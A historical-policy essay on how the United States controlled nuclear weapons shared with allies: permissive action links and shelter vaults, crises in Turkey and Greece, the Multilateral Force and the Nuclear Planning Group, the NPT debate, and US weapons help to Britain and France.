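Loading bombs from a guarded bunker took hours, and keeping them on alert aircraft had alarmed Holifield. Moving many bombs out of a bunker in a crisis could also have looked like preparation for an attack, and an attack on the base could have cut off access to the bunker without destroying it. In the late 1980s the United States began to solve these problems by building vaults into the floors of hardened aircraft shelters. Each vault holds up to four weapons and sinks into the concrete under a thick lid. A few armourers can raise it and load the aircraft above it in minutes. Cameras, motion detectors and other sensors monitor for intruders. The United States built 215 vaults at 13 sites in seven countries.

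A vault lets the ally's pilot get the bomb into use almost as quickly as if it were already on the aircraft, while keeping it out of his reach in peacetime. Majnemer (2025) counts only about 100 American bombs still in Europe, in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. All of them have permissive action links and remain in the custody of American forces. Each bomb in a host's shelter is therefore behind two American barriers, the guarded vault around it and the lock inside it. The guards and the vault matter because the lock cannot stop anyone from carrying the bomb away.

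### Delays, and weapons without locks

By March 1963 the programme had the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). But among the weapons that had caused the trouble, the Thors in Britain never had such locks, and the Jupiters in Turkey had none during the Cuban missile crisis. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the Jupiters rather than let anyone launch them without the president's authority.

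Many battlefield weapons still had no locks twelve years after Kennedy's order, and not all of them had locks until about 1976. In 1981, roughly half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks with five-digit combinations. Artillery shells, demolition charges and short-range missiles relied on these locks long after newer bombs had coded switches. Weapons "fitted with PALs" could therefore have very different degrees of protection.

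Britain did not fit permissive action links to its own nuclear bombs. Until 1998, the RAF armed them with a cylindrical key like that of a bicycle lock, according to a BBC investigation described in Schneier's *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (2007). An armourer opened a panel held by two screws, inserted the key and turned it 90 degrees, with no need for a code or a second person. Civil servants had proposed permissive action links, but the armed forces resisted them, according to Jones's *British nukes were protected by bike locks*. British submarine commanders could still in theory launch their missiles without a code from the prime minister, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007), and the defence ministry defended its safeguards. Britain relied on procedure and on trust in its officers. It had built vaults for its bombs at Brüggen, an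 RAF base in Germany, so some weapons on an ally's soil may have had no coded lock as late as the 1990s.

The best-known story about a badly kept code concerns American missiles based in the United States. Bruce Blair, a Princeton scholar, maintained that until 1977 the crews of Minuteman intercontinental missiles had to set a panel in their control centres to eight zeros before they could fire. The US Air Force told Congress that such a code "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) quoted this denial and repeated his claim, adding that every crew knew the code. According to the National Park Service, he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, partly as a Minuteman launch officer. The Air Force's denial could be true even if Blair is right, because no one has ever fired a Minuteman in war and the panels could have been set to zeros without a launch. Blair is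 probably right about the setting during his own years of service, but this does not prove that it applied to every missile throughout the period.

This panel was also different from the lock in a bomb. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 the Pentagon was still putting off a decision on locks for the missiles until it had a feasibility study. If Blair is right, the commanders who had to operate the panel made it pointless because they worried more about a failed launch than an unauthorised one. Everyone would have known which code to dial, so having a million or a hundred million possible codes would have given no protection.

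### Greece and Turkey, 1974

US officials had worried about their nuclear weapons in Turkey since a military coup there in 1960. According to the National Security Archive, congressional staff heard that General Norstad had twice almost ordered all the weapons out, though Norstad said his officers had only checked routine evacuation plans. On 15 July 1974 the Greek junta engineered a coup in Cyprus, and five days later Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey seemed close to war, and officials now worried about the American nuclear weapons in both countries.

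When the Turkish troops landed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave US European Command an order about aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. The order appears in the Department of Defense's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, but censors have blacked out the words that would explain it. He most likely ordered nuclear weapons taken off the aircraft and missiles. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, assured the British foreign secretary by telephone that nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured". It is well documented that American forces did something to protect the weapons, but the details are an inference.

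Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, adds in his memoirs that during a quarrel between two NATO allies in 1974, Schlesinger learned that many battlefield weapons had no locks and that some of the allies' commanders wanted the weapons. Reed does not name the countries, but Greece and Turkey fit the description. Seizure was plausible that week, because the Greeks commandeered an American merchant ship towing ten barges of munitions, three of them destined for Turkey, and unloaded the cargo in Greece.

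A year later Congress had cut off military aid to Turkey, and the Turks were taking over American installations. In August 1975 Schlesinger suggested to President Ford that Washington tell the Turks there had been some "mistake" and then remove the weapons. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, mentioned that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently the storage sites. An American officer at a site could choose to open fire if he lost contact with the outside, and Brown wanted to limit that discretion to an obvious raid. He also thought the Turks had behaved very responsibly. More than ten years after Kennedy's order, the plan for a crisis with a host country still relied on removing the weapons quietly or defending them with armed guards.

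### Incirlik, 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik, the air base in southern Turkey where the United States keeps its bombs, refuelled fighters flown by the plotters. The government afterwards arrested the base's Turkish commander. The authorities also cut the outside electricity for about a week, and the Americans ran their part of the base on generators.

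Common estimates put about 50 American nuclear bombs at Incirlik. No public evidence shows that the plotters or the government tried to reach them, or that anyone touched a lock. The coup attempt did show that the host also controls the power supply, the airspace and the roads at such a base. American guards could have held the vaults for a while, but they could hardly have flown the bombs out without Turkish cooperation. In those circumstances the locks were valuable mainly because they reduced what anyone would gain by seizing a bomb.

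### What a clean record can prove

Discipline, guards and the fact that few people want to start a nuclear war explain much of the absence of unauthorised use, even without coded locks. There was no unauthorised use from 1958 to 1962, before the weapons had these locks, and none involving British bombs that used a bicycle-lock key.

The case for the later locks therefore rests mostly on engineering. A laboratory can attack its own lock as often as it likes, so Livermore's work by 1964 is better evidence than fifty years without an attempted theft, though outsiders have to take the results largely on trust. The episodes in Greece and Turkey are evidence of how far the owner relied on the locks. In both 1974 and 1975, Schlesinger preferred to move or secure the weapons. Many of them may have had no modern lock at the time, so his decisions are better evidence of how slowly the locks were fitted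 than of how well they worked.

The locks had a clearer effect on American policy. Once they were coming, Kennedy was willing to send the allies more weapons. By the late 1960s there were 7,000 American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe, according to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. The allies had far more weapons on their soil, but the locks kept them from firing a growing number of these, even if they seized them. A host country could still refuse to let its pilots take off, but the code gave it no say in when the United States would release a weapon or what targets its pilots would be given.

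## Consultation rules: from the Multilateral Force to the Nuclear Planning Group

In the 1960s NATO considered two ways to give the allies a say in when Washington would release a nuclear weapon. One was a nuclear fleet that several allies would own and crew together, and that could launch only if more than one government consented. The other was consultation, which costs far less. NATO never built the fleet, and it still relies on consultation.

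### A fleet with several owners

In December 1960 the United States told the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, that it intended to create a Multilateral Force (MLF). Kennedy and Macmillan announced the plan publicly in December 1962, when the force could still have included bombers and submarines, and two months later Kennedy settled on surface ships (Alberque, 2017, *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*).

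NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018) reprints an "obituary" for the Multilateral Force in which the New York Times reporter Max Frankel described the final plan. Twenty-five ships would carry 200 Polaris missiles, which the US Navy had developed for submarines. Four or more allies would share the fleet's $5 billion cost. Sailors from several navies would serve on each ship, so that no government could withdraw its part of the fleet or use it alone. Keeping the missiles at sea would also avoid the protests that nuclear bases attracted on land. The US government hoped that the fleet would discourage France's nuclear programme, eventually persuade Britain to give up its own weapons, and so remove any temptation for West Germany to build a bomb.

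Surface ships are easier to find and sink than submarines, but Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American nuclear submarine programme, had persuaded Kennedy not to let foreign crews aboard the submarines. Livingston Merchant, the diplomat Kennedy sent to promote the plan in Europe, also pointed out that the allies could build surface ships in their own yards.

From June 1964 to the end of 1965, the US Navy tested a mixed crew on the destroyer Claude V. Ricketts, with about half the sailors drawn from six allied navies. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, had recommended the trial in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*. The Secretary of the Navy judged it a success. It showed that sailors from seven countries could run a ship together, but the allies still faced the main difficulty, which was agreeing on who could order a launch.

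### Who could order a launch

According to Time's *Multibafflement*, each partner in the Multilateral Force, including the United States, was to have a veto over the missiles. By 1965, according to Frankel, the United States still had its veto, but a launch would need orders from the American president and at least two other leaders, under a system that nobody had yet worked out.

According to the US State Department record of a White House meeting in February 1963, Kennedy wondered whether the Multilateral Force could attract anyone unless the United States gave up its veto, and he saw no justification for giving it up. He also didn't see why the Europeans should trust one another more than they trusted the United States. Walt Rostow, one of his advisers, replied that the Germans cared less about control than about "first-class citizenship" in the alliance.

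*Nervous Allies and Trump* (Betts, 2025) explains why no launch rule could have satisfied the allies. It quotes an old complaint that nobody knew whether the Europeans wanted a finger on the trigger "or on the safety catch". Only the power to fire without American consent would have relieved an ally's fear of abandonment, and the United States would not grant it. A veto over the fleet would not have relieved the fear of entrapment in an unwanted nuclear war, because the United States could still fire all its other weapons.

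### What each extra veto costs

Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, offers a simple model of the choice. Suppose that four allies own a deterrent together and vote on whether to retaliate. After a real attack, each votes to retaliate with probability 0.85. When there has been no attack, each still votes to retaliate, by mistake, with probability 0.05. If the four vote independently and at least *t* votes are needed, the probability of retaliating after a real attack is

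R(*t*) = Σ C(4, *k*) × 0.85^*k* × 0.15^(4−*k*), summed from *k* = *t* to 4,

where C(4, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of four. Replacing 0.85 with 0.05 and 0.15 with 0.95 gives the probability of retaliating by mistake.

| Who must agree | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, alone | 85% | 5% |
| Any two of the four | 98.8% | 1.4% |
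| Any three of the four | 89.0% | 0.05% |
| The owner and at least two others | 79.8% | 0.04% |
| All four, so that each has a veto | 52.2% | 0.0006% |

With four vetoes, a mistaken launch happens only if all four governments make a mistake at once, which has a probability of 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. But the probability that all four are willing to launch a real response is also lower, at 0.85⁴, or 0.522. The fourth row shows the rule that Frankel reported for the MLF, applied to four members. Compared with a single owner, this rule makes a mistaken launch much less likely and a real response slightly less likely.

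In the model, an aggressor attacks if its expected gain exceeds its expected loss. Against a single owner, the gain from an unanswered attack would have to be more than 5.7 times the loss from retaliation. Against four members with vetoes, the gain would have to be only about 9 per cent larger than the loss. But the loss from nuclear retaliation would far exceed anything an attacker could hope to gain, so even a 52 per cent chance of retaliation might deter it.

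The model's weakest part is its assumption that votes are independent, which Aambø concedes is highly unlikely. Allies share intelligence, so if all four relied on the same American radar, one false alarm could mislead them all, and the extra vetoes would give less protection than the table suggests. Aambø compares NATO as it stands to the single-owner rule, because the country that owns the weapons controls their use.

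### How the fleet sank

West Germany was the keenest partner. It offered to pay 40 per cent of the cost, with the United States paying another 40 per cent. The offer alarmed many of the other allies, who suspected a first step towards German control of nuclear weapons. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard added to their alarm by declaring that Bonn and Washington could share weapons between themselves if NATO did not agree. France opposed the fleet because it would strengthen American leadership of the alliance.

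Britain proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead, made up mainly of British bombers and British and American submarines, with a smaller part for mixed-nationality crews. President Lyndon Johnson realised that no plan would be acceptable to both Bonn and London. Alberque recounts a joke by the Bavarian politician Franz-Josef Strauss that the British fleet, which nobody had built, had torpedoed the MLF, which had never sailed. In December 1965 Johnson and Erhard issued a joint communiqué that did not mention the MLF.

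### The Athens guidelines

NATO had already agreed on a more modest rule. Its ministers met in Athens in May 1962, and the communiqué, NATO (1962), covers what became known as the Athens guidelines on the role of nuclear weapons. Dirk Stikker, the secretary general, had prepared for the meeting with an April report on NATO defence policy that had the control and sharing of nuclear forces as a main theme.

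The United States and Britain, which owned the weapons, promised to consult the Council, "if time permits", before using them anywhere in the world. According to the guidelines, there would be no time to consult if the Soviet Union launched an unmistakable nuclear attack on Western Europe, but consultation should be possible after a conventional attack or a smaller nuclear one.

This escape clause let the owner decide whether there was time to consult. Some such clause was unavoidable, because having to convene more than a dozen governments while missiles were in the air would have made the deterrent less credible. The clause also left consultation in place where the Europeans needed it most, after a conventional attack, when NATO would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, very possibly on German soil.

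The allies gained two more things at Athens. Harold Watkinson, the British defence minister, told Parliament that a committee of all members would exchange information about NATO's nuclear defences, and that the non-nuclear members now had greater assurance that the weapons would be available (Hansard 1962). But Stikker's idea of a smaller group with political control over NATO's nuclear weapons attracted little interest.

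### The Nuclear Planning Group

Interest in a smaller group revived as the MLF failed. An American assessment from February 1965 (National Security Archive, 1965) predicted that the West German government would want an important role in nuclear planning and the status that came with it. According to a record in the National Security Archive, Denis Healey, the British defence minister, had told McNamara that the exercise was mainly valuable as education, and he doubted that this required ships. McNamara thought the problem was much bigger and that the German public also had to be considered.

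In mid-1965 McNamara nevertheless proposed a committee of defence ministers on nuclear consultation. Its planning group of the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey met in Washington in February 1966 and discussed the Soviet threat, the forces available, the plans for using them and the likely results of a nuclear war. In December 1966 NATO made the arrangement permanent as the Nuclear Planning Group, which first met in April 1967. According to *Europe, France and nuclear deterrence*, the United States aimed to reassure the Europeans and prevent new arsenals while keeping control of decisions on use. At first the larger allies had permanent seats and the others took turns, but since 1979 every participating country has had a seat. France is the only NATO member that does not take part.

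Members see American briefings on forces, threats and plans, though the United States chooses what to show them. They can comment at three levels. A staff group prepares papers, ambassadors discuss them, and defence ministers meet with the secretary general as chair. Since 1977 the United States has also led a High Level Group of senior officials from national capitals, which advises the ministers.

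NATO works by consensus, so a single member can block a common policy. According to Aambø, a nuclear mission with the American weapons in Europe also needs political approval from the Nuclear Planning Group. Formally, this gives the allies something close to a veto over NATO's use of those bombs. But the president can order a strike with American forces outside these arrangements, and no ally can make him release a weapon. The White House stated in November 1965, in a text that NATO reprints, that no American warhead held for the allies could be used without the president's specific authorisation.

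### The political guidelines of 1969

The group's first major achievement was a set of Provisional Political Guidelines, adopted in 1969, for the first defensive use of tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons. British and West German officials led the drafting. The guidelines treated such use mainly as a political signal to persuade Moscow to stop, and much less as a way to win a battle. NATO also agreed that year to give special weight in any consultation to the countries most directly concerned, such as those on whose territory the weapons would explode.

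The group also examined atomic demolition munitions, which were in effect nuclear landmines. To block an invasion, they would have had to go off very early, before politicians had much time to think. The ministers decided to treat them with the same caution as other tactical nuclear weapons.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and sharing

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, "directly, or indirectly". Article II forbids the other members from receiving either. The American and Soviet negotiators who drafted these articles in New York in September 1966 left room for an American bomb in a German aircraft shelter, even though it might seem to break both.

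Alberque reconstructs the bargain from declassified records. The Soviet negotiators wanted to rule out any joint force that might give West Germany control of nuclear weapons, and the Americans gave up the MLF. In exchange, the Soviets dropped language that would have barred allies from training to use nuclear weapons, hosting them or having "access" to them. The two sides agreed that the treaty would state only what it prohibited and would cover warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them. Consultation within an alliance therefore remained possible.

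American officials then wrote down their interpretation of the treaty. Under it, stationing weapons in an allied country was not a transfer as long as the United States kept control of them, and allies could plan together. If NATO decided to go to war, the treaty "would no longer be controlling". The officials gave this text to the Soviet delegation in April 1967 and received no comment. The legal argument depends on the United States having real custody in peacetime, which the Holifield subcommittee had doubted a few years earlier.

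Alberque concludes that Russia misreads this history in its more recent claim that sharing violates the treaty. Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, is less sure. She points out that negotiating records can settle a treaty's meaning only if they show what all the negotiating states understood, and the Americans had shared their interpretation with only some of those states. They published it eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. A Swedish diplomat confirmed in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing about the American interpretation. Hood finds the treaty ambiguous on stationing, training and joint planning, because "transfer" and "control" can each mean more than one thing.

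She finds no such ambiguity about war. The treaty has no wartime exception, and a state must give three months' notice before leaving. In 1985 its members also agreed on the importance of preventing proliferation "under any circumstances". Handing American bombs to allied pilots in a war would therefore violate the treaty.

Alberque makes a good case about what the two superpowers intended, but Hood is more convincing on what the other countries agreed to. Her argument about war is especially awkward for NATO, because an allied pilot would receive a bomb only in wartime. The treaty would probably not stop anyone then, but the dispute damages its authority in peacetime. At the treaty's 2022 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called nuclear sharing a clear violation. A year later, President Vladimir Putin cited NATO's example when he announced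 that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus.

Hood suggests that opponents of sharing should instead rely on Article VI, which obliges the treaty's members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. She argues that meaningful progress would by now have required NATO to start giving up sharing.

### The Nuclear Consultative Group with South Korea

In 2023 the United States and South Korea set up a Nuclear Consultative Group, which Betts compares to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. The new group has only two members, so Seoul can't form a coalition with other allies before consulting Washington. The United States also keeps no nuclear bombs in South Korea for South Korean pilots to carry. Instead, the two governments plan how South Korean conventional forces would operate alongside American nuclear forces. South Korea can refuse to contribute its conventional forces, but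 it has no veto over an American launch.

The group held its third meeting in June 2024, when the two governments reaffirmed its work on joint planning. Writing in early 2025, Betts expected the existing arrangements to continue unless the alliance collapsed. He discusses a survey in which many members of the South Korean elite favoured "dual control" of nuclear weapons. He notes that if this meant either government could veto their use, it would protect South Korea from entrapment but not from abandonment.

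### Does consultation change anything?

Betts thinks that nuclear sharing has been largely symbolic since the 1960s. It does not let an ally use nuclear weapons if Washington breaks its promise, or stop Washington from using them against the ally's wishes. Nor has it changed who has the authority to start a nuclear war. His view has some historical support. In October 1973, more than six years after the Nuclear Planning Group was created, the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces worldwide during a war in the Middle East, and most of its allies learned of it only afterwards.

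Mattelaer (2019), in *Articulating the logic of nuclear-sharing*, replies that sharing has given non-nuclear allies a voice on NATO's nuclear posture and made the alliance more cohesive. The guidelines of 1969 are good evidence for this. In a crisis a president may have only minutes to consult anyone, and will probably choose from options that planners prepared years earlier. An ally that helped shape those options has had some influence even if the president does not consult it during the crisis. The extent of that influence is unknown, because no president has ever had to decide whether to follow the guidelines.

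Consultation also helped governments defend restraint at home. In September 1966 Erhard told Johnson that nobody expected a "hardware solution" any longer, as long as the German people knew what say they would have in nuclear strategy. He could present a seat in the planning group as a gain while giving up the fleet, and the Americans could then offer Moscow a treaty that ruled the fleet out. It is harder to establish how far this kept allies from building their own bombs.

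Betts accepts that symbols can matter politically, but he thinks symbolic coordination can hide the allies' dilemma only as long as their confidence in the United States does not fall much further.

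## Britain and France: weapons technology handed over, and refused

Dual keys, coded locks and consultation applied to weapons that the United States owned. Britain and France wanted bombs of their own, and both asked Washington for help. Washington worked with Britain during the Second World War, ended that cooperation in 1946, and from 1958 gave Britain more nuclear help than it gave any other country. It refused to help France build a nuclear force until about 1970, when it began helping in secret. Both allies got the bomb anyway, but Britain still relies on American missiles, while France builds its own.

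### The cut-off of 1946

In July 1941 a committee of British scientists reported on how to make a bomb from uranium, and American scientists cited the report when they persuaded President Roosevelt to pay for a programme. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, agreed to merge the two countries' efforts. Each country promised never to use the weapon against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against third parties or giving them information about it. On paper, this gave Britain a veto over the first American bombs, which is more than any NATO ally obtained later. In September 1944 the two leaders initialled a note saying that full collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan until both agreed to end it.

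The promise was a private understanding between two leaders, and it bound neither the next president nor Congress. Hoell (2026) recounts in *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking* that the note disappeared with Roosevelt's death, and that President Truman turned down repeated requests from Clement Attlee, the new prime minister, to continue the collaboration. In August 1946 the McMahon Act ended all collaboration beyond "basic scientific information". Truman's officials argued that sharing with Britain would spoil their plan to put atomic energy under international control.

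Attlee started a weapons programme in January 1947, and Britain tested a bomb in October 1952. By the end of the 1950s it had about 300 nuclear bombs and 180 long-range bombers. Hoell calls Attlee's decision a direct response to the cut-off, but he also finds that British officials had always thought a British bomb "necessary and desirable". Attlee had announced a nuclear research centre at Harwell in October 1945, ten months before the Act. The cut-off probably led Britain to build its bomb alone rather than to build one in the first place.

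British ministers also wanted the bomb for influence over Washington. Churchill told Parliament that without a British contribution, nobody could be sure the Americans would give priority to the targets that most threatened Britain in the first hours of a war. Britain could have made this argument without doubting American loyalty, so a firmer American promise might not have changed its decision.

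### The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958

Washington became more generous once Britain had shown that it could manage alone. In July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, whose preamble notes that both had "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The text, in the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), provides for three main kinds of help:

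- Each government gives the other classified information that will improve its ability to design, develop and make nuclear weapons.
- The United States allows the sale to Britain of one complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with the information needed to build more.
- The United States sells Britain enriched uranium to fuel that plant for ten years.

The agreement gives Britain access to American weapon designs but rules out any transfer of complete nuclear weapons. The United States offered the opposite to allies such as West Germany, whose pilots trained to drop American bombs but never learned how to make them. Britain needs American permission to pass on what it receives to a third country, so it could not have shared American designs with France on its own authority.

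Each government also decides for itself what information to hand over. The U.S. Department of Energy's fact sheet *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) describes the agreement as the most comprehensive of its kind that the United States has with any country. The two governments have amended it ten times since 1958. The latest amendment, in July 2024, removed the end date for transfers of nuclear materials and equipment, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

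### Skybolt and the Nassau agreement

Britain had warheads, but by 1960 it was running out of ways to deliver them. Soviet air defences were getting better at stopping British bombers. Britain's own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, was vulnerable to a surprise attack, and putting it in underground silos would have cost too much. Macmillan shelved it in April 1960, having just arranged to join an American programme for Skybolt, a missile to be launched from bombers.

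An ally that depends on a supplier can lose its supply without any quarrel. In late 1962 Kennedy cancelled the Skybolt missile for American forces because it was late, over budget and technically troubled. An official report to Kennedy, which Hoell quotes, described Britain's claim to be a nuclear power as "mortgaged to SKYBOLT". The cancellation was sensible for the Pentagon, but it could have ended the British deterrent within a few years.

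Kennedy could have let that happen. A policy directive of April 1961 stated that it would be desirable in the long run for Britain to leave "the nuclear deterrent business", and that Washington should not prolong the life of the British bombers if it cancelled Skybolt. But when Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau in December 1962, Kennedy offered to pay half the cost of finishing Skybolt, or to sell Britain another air-launched missile, Hound Dog. Macmillan turned down both and asked for Polaris, the American submarine missile. He led Kennedy to believe that he would resign without it, and the Americans did not want his government to fall. The United States had perhaps more leverage over Britain's nuclear weapons that week than at any other time, but chose not to use it, for reasons that had little to do with nuclear policy.

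Under the agreement, the United States would supply Polaris missiles "on a continuing basis", and Britain would build the submarines and the warheads (The American Presidency Project, *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*). Britain would assign the submarines to NATO and use them to defend the alliance, except where its government "may decide that supreme national interests are at stake". An opposition MP asked whether this left Washington with a veto. Peter Thorneycroft, the defence minister, replied that in such a case Britain had "an absolute right" to use its nuclear weapons for any purpose, and that the British government alone would decide (Hansard, 1963).

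### What Britain can do alone, and for how long

The British force now consists of four submarines with Trident missiles, the American successor to Polaris, and one of them is always at sea. The prime minister can order a launch without any outside input, according to Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025). Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told the House of Commons in February 2026 that the deterrent was "completely operationally independent" (Hansard, *Nuclear Deterrent*, 2026). This seems right in the short term, since neither the 1958 agreement nor the Polaris agreement gives the United States a key, a code or a right to be asked.

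But Britain relies on the United States to keep the force working.

| Part of the force | What Britain supplies | What the United States supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Order to launch | The prime minister's decision | Nothing |
| Submarines | The boats and their crews | Cooperation on nuclear propulsion |
| Missiles | Payment | The missiles, spare parts, technical documents and test range |
| Warheads | The warheads themselves | Design information and some non-nuclear parts |

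The missile terms come from the UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), which the two governments extended to Trident in 1980. Britain has no production line of its own and gets missiles from the same lines as the US Navy, built and inspected to the same standards. For Polaris it paid the normal cost plus 5 per cent towards research and development. The agreement also covers launching, navigation and fire-control equipment, training, and overhaul where the Americans have the capacity. It has no termination clause. SIPRI's *The United Kingdom* describes the British missiles as leased from a pool of 58 shared with the US Navy, while Chatham House says Britain purchases them.

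Even the warheads, which British ministers call sovereign, contain American parts. The Nuclear Information Service, a British group that monitors the nuclear programme, counted 955 non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons that the United States sent to Britain between 2020 and 2023, according to Salisbury CND's *Briefing on US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024).

If all this stopped tomorrow, the crew of the submarine at sea could still fire its missiles. The force would decline over months and years, as parts wore out and Britain could not replace or test its missiles. How quickly depends on British stocks of spare parts, which are secret, and on how much British industry could make. The Polaris agreement entitles Britain to the documents it needs to make parts for maintenance and repair, so the decline might be slower than critics fear. Developing a new missile would be much harder, because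 Britain has not developed a long-range ballistic missile of its own since Blue Streak.

A British defence ministry memo, reproduced in Stewart's *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (2024), is unusually frank about how the United States can use this dependence. A minister had asked how easily Washington could get out of its obligations, and the memo's answer was that either side could end the 1958 agreement with a year's notice. Under the agreement's original text, which is stricter, a government acting alone can end only the article on exchanging information, and only at the close of the first ten-year term or of a later five-year term.

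The United States could, however, withdraw its help without giving notice. When Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, which the memo dates to 1963 to 1971, the Americans withdrew their help on everything except basic technology. They restored it after British scientists resumed testing and showed that they could complete the warhead for Chevaline, a British upgrade of Polaris that took 15 years and cost £1 billion. According to the memo, that work and tests of other advanced designs provided "the key to unlock" the nuclear side of Trident. As in 1958, the United States gave Britain the most help just after Britain had shown that it could manage without it.

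### American refusal and the French bomb

France began later than Britain and had less to work with. De Gaulle set up an atomic energy commission within weeks of Hiroshima, and in 1952 parliament approved a plan to produce plutonium. The government authorised a prototype weapon at the end of 1956, after American and Soviet pressure had forced France and Britain to abandon their invasion of the Suez Canal. Pierre Mendès-France, a former prime minister, thought that a country without the bomb was "nothing in international negotiations".

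De Gaulle asked for American help when he returned to power in 1958. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, told him that American law did not allow it. In September de Gaulle proposed that the United States, Britain and France decide together on world security, including the use of nuclear weapons. Washington refused this too. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, and its first nuclear bomber entered service in 1964.

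By the time Kennedy took office, the test had made France as eligible as Britain under the amended law, and much of the Pentagon wanted to help. Supporters argued that France could spend the money it saved on conventional forces. Hoell quotes Kennedy's fear that help would not persuade de Gaulle to adopt American aims and would "only strengthen him" in his own. After Nassau, Kennedy still offered France Polaris on the same terms as Britain. But France could not yet build suitable warheads or submarines, so missiles alone were of little use to it. The report to Kennedy later called the offer "insulting".

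De Gaulle turned down the American offer of Polaris missiles in January 1963. He also doubted that any country could pull its weapons out of a multilateral force "during the unheard of moments of the atomic apocalypse". This criticism was fair for the proposed mixed-crew fleet, but less so for the British submarines, which kept British crews and took orders from London. NATO never built the multilateral force, so his doubt was never tested.

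The refusal became formal policy in April 1964. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) banned help that would significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of French warheads or strategic missiles. The ban covered sales, joint research and contacts between companies, including contacts through third countries. It exempted allies whose forces would be assigned to NATO unless supreme national interests were at stake. In practice, this exemption applied to Britain.

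In 1966 de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military command, though not out of the alliance. France tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1968 and put its first missile submarine into service in 1971, three years after Britain's first Polaris submarine. Washington's refusal to share weapons technology must have raised the cost of the French force and may well have delayed it, but by 1985 France had built six missile submarines, against Britain's four.

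### Covert help for France

In January 1970 French officials asked the Pentagon directly for technical help with their ballistic missiles, according to *French Nuclear History*, the University of Maryland's collection of declassified papers. *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* (Tertrais, 2011) points out that the papers mark that year as the turning point, when President Nixon decided to help. In March 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommended limited help with missiles and advanced computers, and also considered cooperation on nuclear safety.

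The public learned of this only in 1989, when the Princeton professor Richard Ullman published an article in Foreign Policy judging that the arrangement "almost certainly has violated U.S. law". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reports that the White House confirmed the help but insisted it was legal under a 1961 agreement on training and military planning. Washington had suspended that agreement in 1966 and revived it in 1972. Ullman conceded that much of the technology was unclassified and that the exchanges mostly avoided weapon design, which weakens his legal charge. His concession also shows that France received much less than Britain, which routinely exchanged designs with the Americans.

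Washington tried to use its help to France as leverage. In June 1973 Nixon told the French president, Georges Pompidou, that his offer carried no "political price". The Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*, which summarises the American records, shows that this soon changed. By September Kissinger had approved a rule that he and Nixon would control the pace and scope of all the help. In March 1974, after a dispute with France at an energy conference, the Pentagon planned to freeze or slow its help. In February 1975 Kissinger wanted to "dribble this out", so that Washington would "look forthcoming but maintain control and leverage". That August the next French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, complained to President Ford that the missile talks were moving "very slowly", and Kissinger agreed that there was "footdragging". According to Agence France-Presse's *US secretly helped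 French nuclear program* (2011), Kissinger also hoped to make the French "drool" and think they could compete with Britain, which would weaken European unity.

The United States seems to have gained little from this leverage. A 1974 Pentagon paper acknowledged that French leaders did not regard the help with safety and warhead handling as particularly valuable. New French submarines entered service in 1973, 1974 and 1976, while the Americans were delaying that help. The delays could frustrate French engineers but could not stop the French force, which already worked without American help.

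### Supply as a form of control

A coded lock can immediately stop an ally from firing the weapon it is fitted to, but it gives the owner no further control once the ally has the code. Control through supply cannot stop a launch, so a British prime minister could fire American-built missiles against the president's wishes. Supply control does let the United States influence the force Britain will have in ten years, and perhaps British policy in the meantime.

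This gives Britain something much closer to assured access than the other allies have. A war would probably be over before a cut in supply took effect. A long political dispute is more dangerous, because Washington could reduce its help without announcing it, as it did in the 1960s. Britain has also lost much of its latent capacity to build missiles, since buying them was so much cheaper. American help left Britain with its own bomb but without its own means of delivering it.

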